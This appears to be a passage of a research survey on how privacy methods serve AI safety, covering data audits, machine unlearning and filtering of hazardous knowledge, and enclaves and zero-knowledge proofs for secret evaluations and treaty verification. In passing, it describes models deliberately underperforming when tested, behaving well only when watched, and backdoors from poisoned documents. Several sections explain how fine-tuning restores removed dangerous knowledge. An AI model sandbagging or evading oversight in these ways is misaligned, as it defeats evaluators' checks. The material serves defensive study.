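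The same approach could test a safety promise. Suppose a company tells a regulator that it removed all papers on enhancing viruses from its training data. If an auditor then extracts several pages of one from the model, the company would need to explain how the model learned the text. The explanation might be innocent, such as a copy on another site that the company missed. Phi 4, for example, was not trained on whole copyrighted books but could still complete famous quotations from them.

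Extracting a text from a model can expose a broken promise not to train on it, but a failed extraction does little to show that the promise was kept. Models don't memorize most of their training data, and a refusal can hide what they do memorize, as with GPT-4.1.

A membership test on thousands of virology papers would cover more of the data, but the auditor would need similar papers that the company definitely had not used. Without them, the result could be badly misleading. In the OLMo 2 experiment, training on some scientific papers raised the probability the model assigned to others it had never trained on, and this effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of including a paper. An auditor could easily mistake a model trained on related papers for one trained on the forbidden ones, and collecting more papers would not fix this problem.

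Of the three uses, auditing draws the most on privacy research, which supplied nearly all its methods. Public privacy grants deserve less credit. Google DeepMind researchers led the largest membership study, Meta researchers led the capacity study, and a seed grant from a Stanford institute supported work on defining extractable memorization. Much of the recent interest comes from copyright lawsuits, which give authors and AI companies their own reasons to find out what a model has stored.

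## Unlearning: deleting records and removing dangerous abilities

Researchers use the term "machine unlearning" for two different goals. The first is data removal, which makes a model behave as if given records had never been in its training data. A clinic would want this if its model could recite a patient's letter. The second is capability removal, which makes a model unable to do a dangerous task, such as helping to make a biological weapon, regardless of which data it learned the task from.

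Researchers have an exact definition of successful data removal and a method that achieves it. Removing dangerous capabilities matters far more for catastrophic risk, but it has no such definition, and most attempts have been easy to undo.

### What it means to delete a letter

Suppose Anna Lind asks the cancer clinic to erase her data, as European law allows. The clinic can quickly delete the letter from its files, but the model may have memorized it. Nobody knows how to remove one letter's effect from the weights, because every later training step started from weights that the letter had already changed.

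The clinic could retrain the model from scratch without the letter. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, use that as their definition of success. Let A be the training procedure, U the unlearning procedure, D the other patients' letters and d Anna's. For every set S of possible models, they require

Pr[U(A(D + d), d) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D) ∈ S].

Training involves chance, so retraining without the letter could produce many different models. Unlearning must produce each of them with the same probability as retraining would. No test of the model could then show that the letter had ever been in the training data.

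Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard because it only limits each letter's influence. As Bourtoule and colleagues point out, the limit has to be above zero or the model would learn nothing. Unlearning requires zero influence, but only from the letters of people who ask for deletion.

### Retraining one shard

Retraining a whole model for every request would be very expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA, which organizes the training in advance so that a deletion affects only a small part of it:

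1. The clinic divides its letters at random into, say, 20 shards, with each letter in exactly one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard.
3. Within a shard, it adds the letters in 50 slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. To make a prediction, it combines the answers of all 20 models, for instance by majority vote.
5. When Anna asks for deletion, it finds her shard, goes back to the copy saved before her slice, and retrains that one model from there without her letter.

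The other 19 models never trained on the letter, so the result meets the definition exactly. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that the full method works for any model that learns in increments, including neural networks.

Sharding cuts the work for one deletion to a twentieth, and slicing saves less. If the software trains on each new slice together with all the earlier ones, retraining from a random slice takes on average (2R + 1) / (3R) of the work of retraining the whole shard, where R is the number of slices. For 50 slices, that is about two-thirds.

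The savings shrink as more people ask. If K people ask at random and the clinic handles their requests together, the expected share of the S shards that need retraining is 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K. The table compares this with the speed-ups that Bourtoule and colleagues reported for 20 shards of 50 slices:

| Training data | Requests | Expected shards affected | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
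| Shopping records | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| Photos of house numbers | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45× | under 2 points |
| Photos of many kinds of object | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36× | 19.45 points |

The large loss in the last row came from training each model on too little data for a hard task. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the loss considerably. A chatbot built this way would probably perform poorly and be expensive to run, since each of its 20 models would learn from a twentieth of the text and all 20 would have to run for every answer.

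According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee also requires that deletion requests not depend on how the model has behaved. If a patient asks for deletion because the model recited her letter, the clinic needs a modified method.

Data removal has one fairly direct use against catastrophic risk. Exact removal would eliminate the effect of the 250 poisoned documents behind a backdoor, but someone would have to find them first. If the documents were distributed randomly, they would almost certainly fall in all 20 shards, so SISA would save little retraining. It would save more if the developer had put suspect sources in the same shard, much as Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping data that people are likely to delete.

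### Why there is no exact standard for abilities

A developer who wants a model to be useless for enhancing viruses can't simply use the clinic's definition, because it isn't clear which records to leave out. Papers on enhancing viruses are obvious candidates, but the ability probably also draws on knowledge found in millions of other documents.

An unlearned model could perfectly match a model retrained without the deleted data and still be dangerous, because the retrained model might work out the missing steps for itself. The developer wants nobody to be able to get dangerous help from the model, whatever they type and, if the weights are public, however they train it further. Nobody can test every prompt and every way of training the model, so researchers use sample questions and sample attacks.

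### The WMDP benchmark

The best-known set of questions is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

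The questions are proxies because publishing real weapons knowledge would help attackers. They cover knowledge that leads to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it, or is one component of it. For example, one question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something gene therapists also need to know. Li and colleagues wanted unlearning to lower a model's score on these questions while preserving its score on general tests such as MMLU.

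They argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since it may know the facts without being able to combine them into a plan.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method. They first called it CUT, but later researchers know it as RMU, for "representation misdirection for unlearning". It relies on how a language model processes text. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation, and passes the list to the next layer. RMU replaces the lists for hazardous text with something close to noise. In the form that Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe, the developer does this:

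1. Collect a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of ordinary text.
2. Choose a layer and a random list of numbers, r, of the right length.
3. Train the model to move the layer's output toward r when it reads text from the forget set.
4. At the same time, train it to keep the layer's output unchanged on text from the retain set.

With h(x) for the layer's output on text x, and h₀(x) for the original model's output, the training minimizes

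average of ‖h(x) − r‖² over the forget set + α · average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set,

where ‖·‖² is squared distance and α sets how much the developer cares about ordinary text. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the original model gave (3, 1) for a sentence about a pathogen. If r is (−5, 6), the squared distance starts at 8² + 5² = 89, and training pushes it toward zero. For a sentence about cooking, the distance from the original starts at zero, and training tries to keep it there. Later layers then receive almost nothing useful about the pathogen.

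This looked very promising in 2024. The method greatly reduced scores on WMDP and mostly preserved general ability. Li and colleagues could not recover the knowledge with adversarial prompts or by reading it from the model's internal representations. They intended the method mainly for closed models, where a company would offer the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users, such as virologists.

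WMDP and RMU were still standard points of comparison in late 2026, but researchers have found problems with the scoring. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions, where random guessing would get 25%. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that few MMLU questions cover subjects close to the hazardous ones. A method could therefore wreck a model's knowledge of harmless microbiology without lowering its MMLU score much. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) warns that a low WMDP score alone doesn't show that the forgetting was selective. A model that had forgotten everything would also score about 25%.

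### The argument that unlearning suits privacy better

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., January 2025), by researchers from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, argues that these difficulties are partly inherent. It describes privacy as the most viable use of unlearning, and unlearning as much less suited to controlling dangerous capabilities. The argument has four main premises.

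**The target of removal is harder to define for an ability than for a record.** Anna's letter is one identifiable record, while an ability seems to come from many pieces of knowledge spread through the weights. This is the main reason capability removal has no exact standard. The difference is smaller in practice, because developers of large language models can rarely afford exact data removal and the cheaper methods are approximate. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that tests of deletion give only probable answers, while the law assumes that data is either gone or not.

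**Models can rebuild a dangerous ability from harmless knowledge.** A model that has lost all its examples of security exploits might reconstruct one from basic programming knowledge. This is convincing for hacking, which depends largely on general skill. It is less clear for biology, where some steps depend on facts that a model can't easily deduce. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model might find new routes to a chemical after unlearning the known ones, but they don't report an experiment that shows this.

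**The same knowledge can help or harm, depending on who uses it.** Details of a software flaw help the person repairing it as much as the person attacking it. Removing the knowledge can also weaken other safeguards, because a model that doesn't understand security flaws may fail to notice them. Removal therefore has drawbacks, though they don't show that it is impossible. A company can avoid some of them by giving approved users the original model, but that doesn't work once the weights are public.

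**Developers can't confirm that an ability is gone.** A model may fail every test question and still reveal the knowledge when prompted differently or trained a little more. Barez and colleagues think most methods hide abilities without eliminating them. This was a fair description of the methods available at the time, but better ones could eliminate abilities.

They conclude that unlearning can be only one part of a safety strategy, that researchers should look for cases where data removal works, and that controlling capabilities needs other methods. Few people would dispute the first point, and Li and colleagues had also described unlearning as one part of a larger solution. The stronger claim, that unlearning's limits are fundamental, depends mostly on whether models really do rebuild what was removed.

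Barez and colleagues are also skeptical that unlearning can correct a model's values, which they think emerge from its knowledge and abilities as a whole. They do suggest one way unlearning could help prevent loss of control. Developers might remove what a model knows about its own training and testing, so that it would be less able to behave well only when someone is checking. This would be valuable if it worked, but it is still a proposal.

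### How easily the knowledge comes back

The premise that unlearning hides abilities rather than removing them has held up well for methods like RMU. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis that found much of RMU's effect comes from noise the model adds when it detects hazardous text. If so, the model still has to recognize the subject and may hold much of the knowledge. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly traces the problem to models learning to suppress their knowledge instead of losing it.

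A little more training can restore knowledge that unlearning suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most several hundred training steps, a tiny fraction of what it takes to build a model, consistently undid existing protections. The new training text doesn't always have to be hazardous, so a company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own harmless documents might restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

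This problem is manageable for a closed model, because the developer controls any further training and can screen the model's inputs and outputs. But someone who downloads an open model can retrain it in private and switch off any screening.

### Leaving the text out

Instead of unlearning, developers can filter hazardous text out of the data before training. This produces a model that was never trained on the hazardous text, which is the result data removal tries to imitate. Filtering also helps test whether models rebuild dangerous knowledge from the remaining data.

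O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their full filter had two stages:

1. Software looked for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 91% of the total.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and removed those that looked hazardous.

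The second stage added less than 1% to the compute used for training. For the strictest version, the team skipped that stage and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the data.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. When they had to judge each WMDP answer separately, they did no better than chance. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because the options make some answers easier to guess.

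The team then tried to put the knowledge back. They trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to the threat, which is about 3,000 times the length of the first *Harry Potter* novel. The filtered models still resisted substantially. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of hazardous text:

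| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on hazardous text | resisted | failed |
| Further training on unrelated text | resisted | failed |
| Prompt that contains the answer | failed | resisted |
| Hazardous training and such a prompt | failed | failed |

Data filtering failed when the prompt contained the answer, because a model can use information it reads even if it never learned it in training. This weakness matters for AI agents that search the web, though an attacker could search for the same information. The developer of a closed model could use the weakness by letting only trusted users connect the model to a database of hazardous research.

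The team also trained models on false biology, hoping to protect them further. It didn't help much, and the models sometimes did better on the WMDP questions afterward.

These results are limited evidence that models do not readily rebuild dangerous knowledge from harmless text, because the models were small and WMDP mostly tests facts. A much more capable model might infer missing facts or design an experiment to find them. The attack was also small. It used about 0.06% as many tokens as the model's training and took roughly 17 hours on two chips, and a government or well-funded group could afford far more.

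Many developers already filter hazardous text, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none has explained precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked. Filtering is also common for models of genes and proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms.

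Bengio and colleagues caution that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. It may therefore reduce the danger of biological weapons but do little about loss of control. Developers can identify texts about viruses much more easily than texts that lead a model to cheat on a test.

### Methods from 2026

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026), produced by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes tamper-resistant unlearning among its priorities for open-weight models. This is unlearning that people can't easily undo by training the dangerous knowledge back in. It says that careful selection of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove, and that the best unlearning methods still withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training. The problem is urgent because, by its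 estimate, open models are only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones.

Rathi and Radford filtered more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article on hydroponics has one sentence about food poisoning, for instance, their filter could remove those words and keep the rest. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge.

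At the largest size, an ordinary model could match the token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and the document-filtered model with about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much training text after token filtering as after RMU.

Rathi and Radford also tested the worry that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject can't recognize which questions to refuse. They trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So lacking knowledge doesn't have to create the blind spot that Barez and colleagues feared, at least for simple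 refusals.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by actively suppressing medical knowledge during training. They first filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on some of the removed documents in the opposite direction, adjusting the weights to make the model's predictions worse. The table shows how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with document filtering alone:

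| Weights | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3× | 1.3× | 3.1× |
| 224 million | 1.5× | 1.4× | 4.1× |
| 521 million | 1.5× | 1.4× | 13.5× |
| 1.03 billion | 2.2× | 1.5× | 20.4× |

DETER's advantage grew quickly with model size, but every model eventually regained the removed ability. Even the most resistant model needed additional text equal to only about 0.01% of its original training data. DETER's lead over token filtering also disappeared by the end of a longer attack when models were tested on medical questions rather than medical text.

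This seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models withstood a proportionally larger attack. The most likely explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it could predict the words of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model could. A model can get much better at predicting such papers by learning their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about particular facts, which probably take longer to learn. The same kind of protection can therefore look strong or weak depending on the test.

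Other researchers are trying to make unlearning more selective. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, starts with harmless requests that closely resemble dangerous ones, such as checking a software patch as opposed to exploiting the flaw. The method finds the main directions, V, that the harmless requests use in the model's internal representations. It then passes every weight change ΔW through a filter, P = I − VVᵀ, where I leaves a list of numbers unchanged. For any representation h that lies entirely in those directions, Ph = 0, so

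(ΔW · P)h = 0,

and the change has no effect on it.

In one model, this reduced compliance with dangerous requests from 22.5% to 3.9% while the model still answered all the matched harmless requests correctly. In another, compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A version that edits the weights without training lowered scores on the WMDP security questions by only 2 points in one model and 7 in another. The protection lasted through 100 steps of retraining, but that is 1% of the number O'Brien and colleagues used, so the result is weak evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker.

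### What came from privacy research

Unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it forgets some data and keeps the rest, began in privacy research. According to Li and colleagues, it became popular in response to privacy laws, and most early methods erased specific records or facts. Researchers then applied the same idea to dangerous knowledge.

One technique also carried over from privacy research to safety research. Glarou and Jaggi credit the backward training step in DETER to a 2023 paper by Jang and colleagues on reducing privacy risks in language models. When Glarou and Jaggi compared the step with six alternatives, all more elaborate, it worked best. But training a model in reverse is a simple idea, and safety researchers would probably have thought of it themselves.

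The privacy standard is also a useful point of comparison. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models partly so that others can compare an unlearned model with one that was never trained on the hazardous text. This applies the clinic's test to a whole subject. The comparison can show how close an unlearning method comes to filtering, but not whether the filtered model is safe.

Privacy research's attack tests transferred less well to safety work. Membership inference can help check whether a patient's letter still influences a model, but a model might show no trace of any particular virology paper and still explain the technique in it. Tests of how quickly a model relearns what was removed are more relevant to safety, and Barez and colleagues note that earlier work on image models already used them. Safety researchers had to develop much larger attacks, because a terrorist with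 an open model has more reason to retrain it than a stranger has to recover one patient's letter.

Much of the rest was new. Biosecurity and cybersecurity experts had to decide which knowledge was dangerous and write questions that wouldn't help an attacker. RMU had to remove knowledge of a whole subject, including knowledge from documents the developer had not listed. Filtering for hazardous biology needed its own blocklists and classifiers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, helped lead the work on WMDP, and the UK AI Security Institute helped lead *Deep Ignorance*, so organizations concerned with safety did much of this work themselves.

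A privacy grant for unlearning therefore deserves some credit for the groundwork for removing dangerous abilities, even if its only aim is to remove patients' records, as in the NSF's project on auditing medical models.

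## Secure computation for checking models and agreements

Outsiders have little way to check a developer's claim that it has removed dangerous knowledge from a model. A regulator or rival government may want to know how the model does on a biology test, what data trained it, or whether the version on sale is the one that passed. The developer will usually refuse to hand over the weights, data or code needed to check. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) gives two reasons: leading models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and governments increasingly treat the weights as a matter of national security.

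Checkers also need to keep their tests secret. A test of weapons knowledge may contain facts that no government wants a company to store, and any test loses its value once its questions reach the training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. If a checker uses the developer's ordinary online service, the developer can read every question.

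Secure computation, which calculates on hidden inputs or proves facts about them, offers a way around this.

### Four techniques

Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own input hidden. They split every number into random-looking shares. Suppose the secret is 7 and the arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The owner gives away a random share, 52, and keeps 55. The shares add up to 107, which counts as 7, but neither reveals anything by itself. To add two hidden numbers, each party just adds its shares. To multiply hidden numbers x and y, the parties need shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. They reveal only d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random, and then calculate shares of

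xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

For x = 7, y = 3, a = 4 and b = 1, this gives 4 + 3×1 + 2×4 + 3×2 = 21.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without the key. A toy version, much too weak to use, multiplies every number by a secret key, say 17, so 2 and 3 become 34 and 51. A server without the key can add them to get 85, and the owner divides by 17 to get 5. Real schemes also allow multiplication, and they add random noise for security. The noise grows with each operation, so the server has to keep refreshing the encrypted numbers, which is slow.

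To use a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first publishes a commitment to its model, which is a short string calculated from the weights. The developer can't later find different weights that produce the same string. It then proves that a particular answer came from the committed model, without revealing the weights.

Checking such a proof takes much less work than running the model again. Running a model mostly means multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that table A times table B equals table C. The checker can pick a random list of numbers, r, and compare C·r with A·(B·r). If each table has 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to recompute C, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail. Many proof systems extend this idea to whole models and disguise the numbers so that the checker never sees the tables.

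A secure enclave, a protected area of a chip, relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, so staff at the data center see only scrambled data. The chip also calculates a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a key derived from the burned-in secrets. Outsiders compare the fingerprint with the one they expect, a step called attestation, and send their data only if the two match.

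The techniques differ greatly in cost and in the trust they require:

| Technique | Cost | Whom users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation | Heavy network traffic, because the parties must exchange messages to multiply hidden numbers | Some of the parties not to pool their shares; in basic versions, everyone to follow the rules |
| Homomorphic encryption | Typically thousands of times slower than ordinary computing, or worse | Nobody to keep the data secret, but the server might run the wrong program |
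| Zero-knowledge proof | Tens of times the cost of running the model, at best | Nobody, apart from the mathematics |
| Secure enclave | Under 5% extra | The chipmaker, the software in the enclave, and the cloud company not to conspire with the chipmaker |

A further drawback for safety testing is that a zero-knowledge proof protects the model's weights but not a secret test. The developer's own computers run the model on the test questions, so the developer can read them.

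### A secret biology test

Suppose a developer has a model with 70 billion weights, and a government institute has 200 secret questions about enhancing viruses. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the model answers 120 or more correctly. With an enclave, they could find out like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, and the institute publishes one to its questions and answers. Neither can now swap in a weaker model or a harder test.
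2. Together they write a short program. It checks both files against the commitments, puts the questions to the model, counts the correct answers, and outputs only "120 or more" or "under 120".
3. One of them starts the enclave. Each sends it a fresh random number and makes sure that the signed report contains that number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. Each compares the fingerprint with that of the software they approved, then sends its own file over an encrypted connection.
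5. The enclave runs the test, sends both sides the result and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

Multi-party computation could give the same result without a trusted chip, but far more slowly.

The institute learns one bit about the model. At 16 bits per weight, the weights contain 1.12 trillion bits, so even a test designed to steal them would reveal almost nothing. Repeated runs leak more. If the institute can change the threshold each time, it can find the exact score in only eight runs by halving the range of possible scores with each one. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the number of runs in advance.

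The narrow output protects the model but makes a poor safety test. A low score might mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or just that it used the wrong answer format. Evaluators normally tell these apart by reading the answers, changing the prompts and trying again. A model might also recognize that it is being tested and do badly on purpose, even if it has never seen the questions. The result also applies only to the committed weights, so the developer could sell access to a different model unless it also proves which weights its public service uses.

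### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops the PySyft library, tried a procedure of this kind in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used an Nvidia H100 chip with an enclave in Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic supplied GPT-2 as a stand-in for its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. Each side also provided a made-up version of its file so that the other could write and test code without seeing the real one.

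Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the evaluation took under two hours. The team itself recorded 28 minutes for agreeing on the evaluation and running it, including 71 seconds for moving the files and computing.

The trial showed that a company and a government body could approve a program together and run it in an enclave, but because the model and the questions were already public, it did not show that an enclave would protect anything valuable. Five questions are also too few to measure a model's knowledge of biology. GPT-2 is tiny, whereas a frontier model would need many enclaves working together, and the timing of messages between them could leak information about the model. Each side also revealed something it might want to hide in a real test. The institute could see the model's design, and Anthropic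 could read the evaluation code.

The first test with real secrets came in 2026. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model from Google DeepMind. One set of prompts, which no model had ever processed, came from the industry group MLCommons and covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, held the keys to these prompts and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute brought its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. The first edition of the Singapore Consensus, in 2025, had called for this kind of secure evaluation infrastructure.

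This was much closer to real use, but the evaluators still had to trust Google more than the theory requires. The team judged it too much work to rebuild Google's software from open-source parts, so AVERI agreed to use an enclave containing some code it couldn't inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and a Google service verified the signed reports. Trask, Messing and colleagues disclose these limitations and plan to reduce them.

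A more basic difficulty is that Google, which wasn't supposed to see the evaluators' questions, owned both the model and the cloud. Enclaves protect customers from a dishonest cloud company as long as it doesn't conspire with the chipmaker. Intel and Nvidia made the chips, which gave the evaluators some independent protection, but a skeptical government would probably want the enclave in somebody else's data center.

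Flash Lite ran on a single H100. The next step is to connect many enclaves so they can hold models with trillions of weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than computing, which was no longer the main obstacle.

### The price of a proof

Enclaves may never satisfy a checker who distrusts the chipmaker. Zero-knowledge proofs would, and they have improved quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a system for proving inference (the running of a finished model). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares FlashProve with Solberg's own system, also called Sable, and with zkLLM from 2024. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times for a proof about training.

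| System | Largest or typical model | What the proof covers | Time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One run of the model | 388 seconds | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | about 220 seconds | yes |
| zkLLMPoT | Several, up to 13 billion | A training challenge of 512 tokens | 131 seconds | yes |

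The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve time follows from its reported speed of 111 tokens a second. The hardware differs, so the times in the table are only roughly comparable. Older methods on ordinary processors remain very slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a 16-token proof for GPT-2 Small took 104 seconds.

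FlashProve's model is large but uses only about 16 billion of its weights for any one token. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and an observer could reconstruct them after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

According to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a passage as an ordinary server takes to read it. No company would pay that for every answer from a popular chatbot. But a checker could demand proofs for one random answer in a thousand, after the developer had committed to all of them. At 80 times the normal cost, this would add about 8%. If 1% of the answers came from an unapproved model, 300 proofs would expose at least one of them with probability

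1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Today's systems are not quite ready for this. FlashProve handles passages of 1,024 tokens, but people now give chatbots entire books. By default, each proof confirms only the most likely next token, so an ordinary answer requires many proofs.

The systems also prove results about a slightly different version of the model from the one companies run. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and the last digits can vary from one run to the next. FlashProve and Sable use a version that works entirely in whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chooses the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. A proof about the whole-number version therefore gives little information about the original, so the company would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers.

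Song proposes proving random pieces of the ordinary computation instead. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the work in every answer without being detected. Stricter settings are possible, but the proofs then require more computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that takes milliseconds because it checks only a path of neurons through the model, but each proof includes the weights along that path.

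Proofs of training are much further from frontier scale. The challenge in *zkLLMPoT* covers 512 tokens, while frontier developers train on trillions. At the speed reported for the largest model, a single prover would need about 8,000 years to cover one trillion tokens. Checkers would therefore have to rely on random samples, which would expose a model trained largely on forbidden data but probably miss a small addition. For example, a checker would need almost two million samples for a 95% chance of finding one of the 250 poisoned documents in the training data of the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained.

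Some of the underlying cryptography is also newly in doubt. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell which tools for checking AI are affected, if any. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

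The tools use different mathematics, so a single weakness is unlikely to break them all. FlashProve and Sable rely mainly on hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint. zkLLM uses elliptic curves. Enclaves depend on digital signatures, and anyone who could forge a chipmaker's signature could pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave. The two companies say the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Chipmakers could adopt these standards for future enclaves but might find it hard to change the signatures on chips already in use.

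### Checking an agreement between states

Baker and colleagues consider a harder problem, in which rival states agree to rules on large-scale AI. By that they mean work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Each state would confidentially declare its large computing clusters and what it used them for. Inspectors would then have four subgoals:

- confirm that the declarations are accurate, for example that a given training run really produced a given model;
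- confirm that the declared models, data and code follow the rules, for instance by running safety tests;
- confirm that known clusters did no large undeclared work;
- confirm that the state has no hidden clusters or large collections of scattered chips.

A cheating state will choose whichever subgoal is easiest to evade. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, the state would build a hidden cluster, and better cryptography for checking declarations would not change that.

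Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each meant to cover all four subgoals:

| Layer | How it works | Confidentiality technology |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Secure enclaves |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Jointly secured computers |
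| Analog sensors | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work and rerun parts of it | Jointly secured computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Not central |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Not central |
| Intelligence | Agencies gather evidence, including by spying | Not central |

The jointly secured computers rely more on guards and locked doors than on advanced cryptography. In one version, the inspectors supply a small cluster and make sure nobody tampers with it. The inspected state brings in its weights and data, and controls everything that leaves the building. The inspectors can run their tests but take away only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". This gives both sides much the same protection as the enclave in the biology test, without requiring either to trust a chipmaker's security features. Ordinary privacy grants fund little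 of this work.

Most of the unsolved problems with the three technical layers involve hardware. Enclaves have a poor security record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its and AMD's technologies for enclaves and the secret keys behind them. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with software updates, but others are permanent, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Engineers also need a reliable way to compare a finished chip with its published design, because a manufacturer could add a hidden backdoor. They still have to develop network taps, sensors and tamper-proof server cases that both sides can trust.

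Even with secure hardware, inspectors would face a difficult software problem. They would have to recognize a forbidden training run from records of the chips' activity, even if a state had disguised it as something else. The rules also have to restrict the right thing, because a state could follow a limit on computing power and still build a dangerous model.

The most important use of secure computation would be to check an agreement between the United States and China. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). President Trump said in November that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The governments would have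 to define these guardrails before inspectors could verify compliance.

Security features in the chips would probably be the hardest layer for China and the United States to accept. Chinese officials would have to trust American-designed chips with Chinese secrets, and American officials would have to trust the data from Huawei's chips. Taps and sensors that both governments have examined seem more promising, though they need more development.

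### Access by contract

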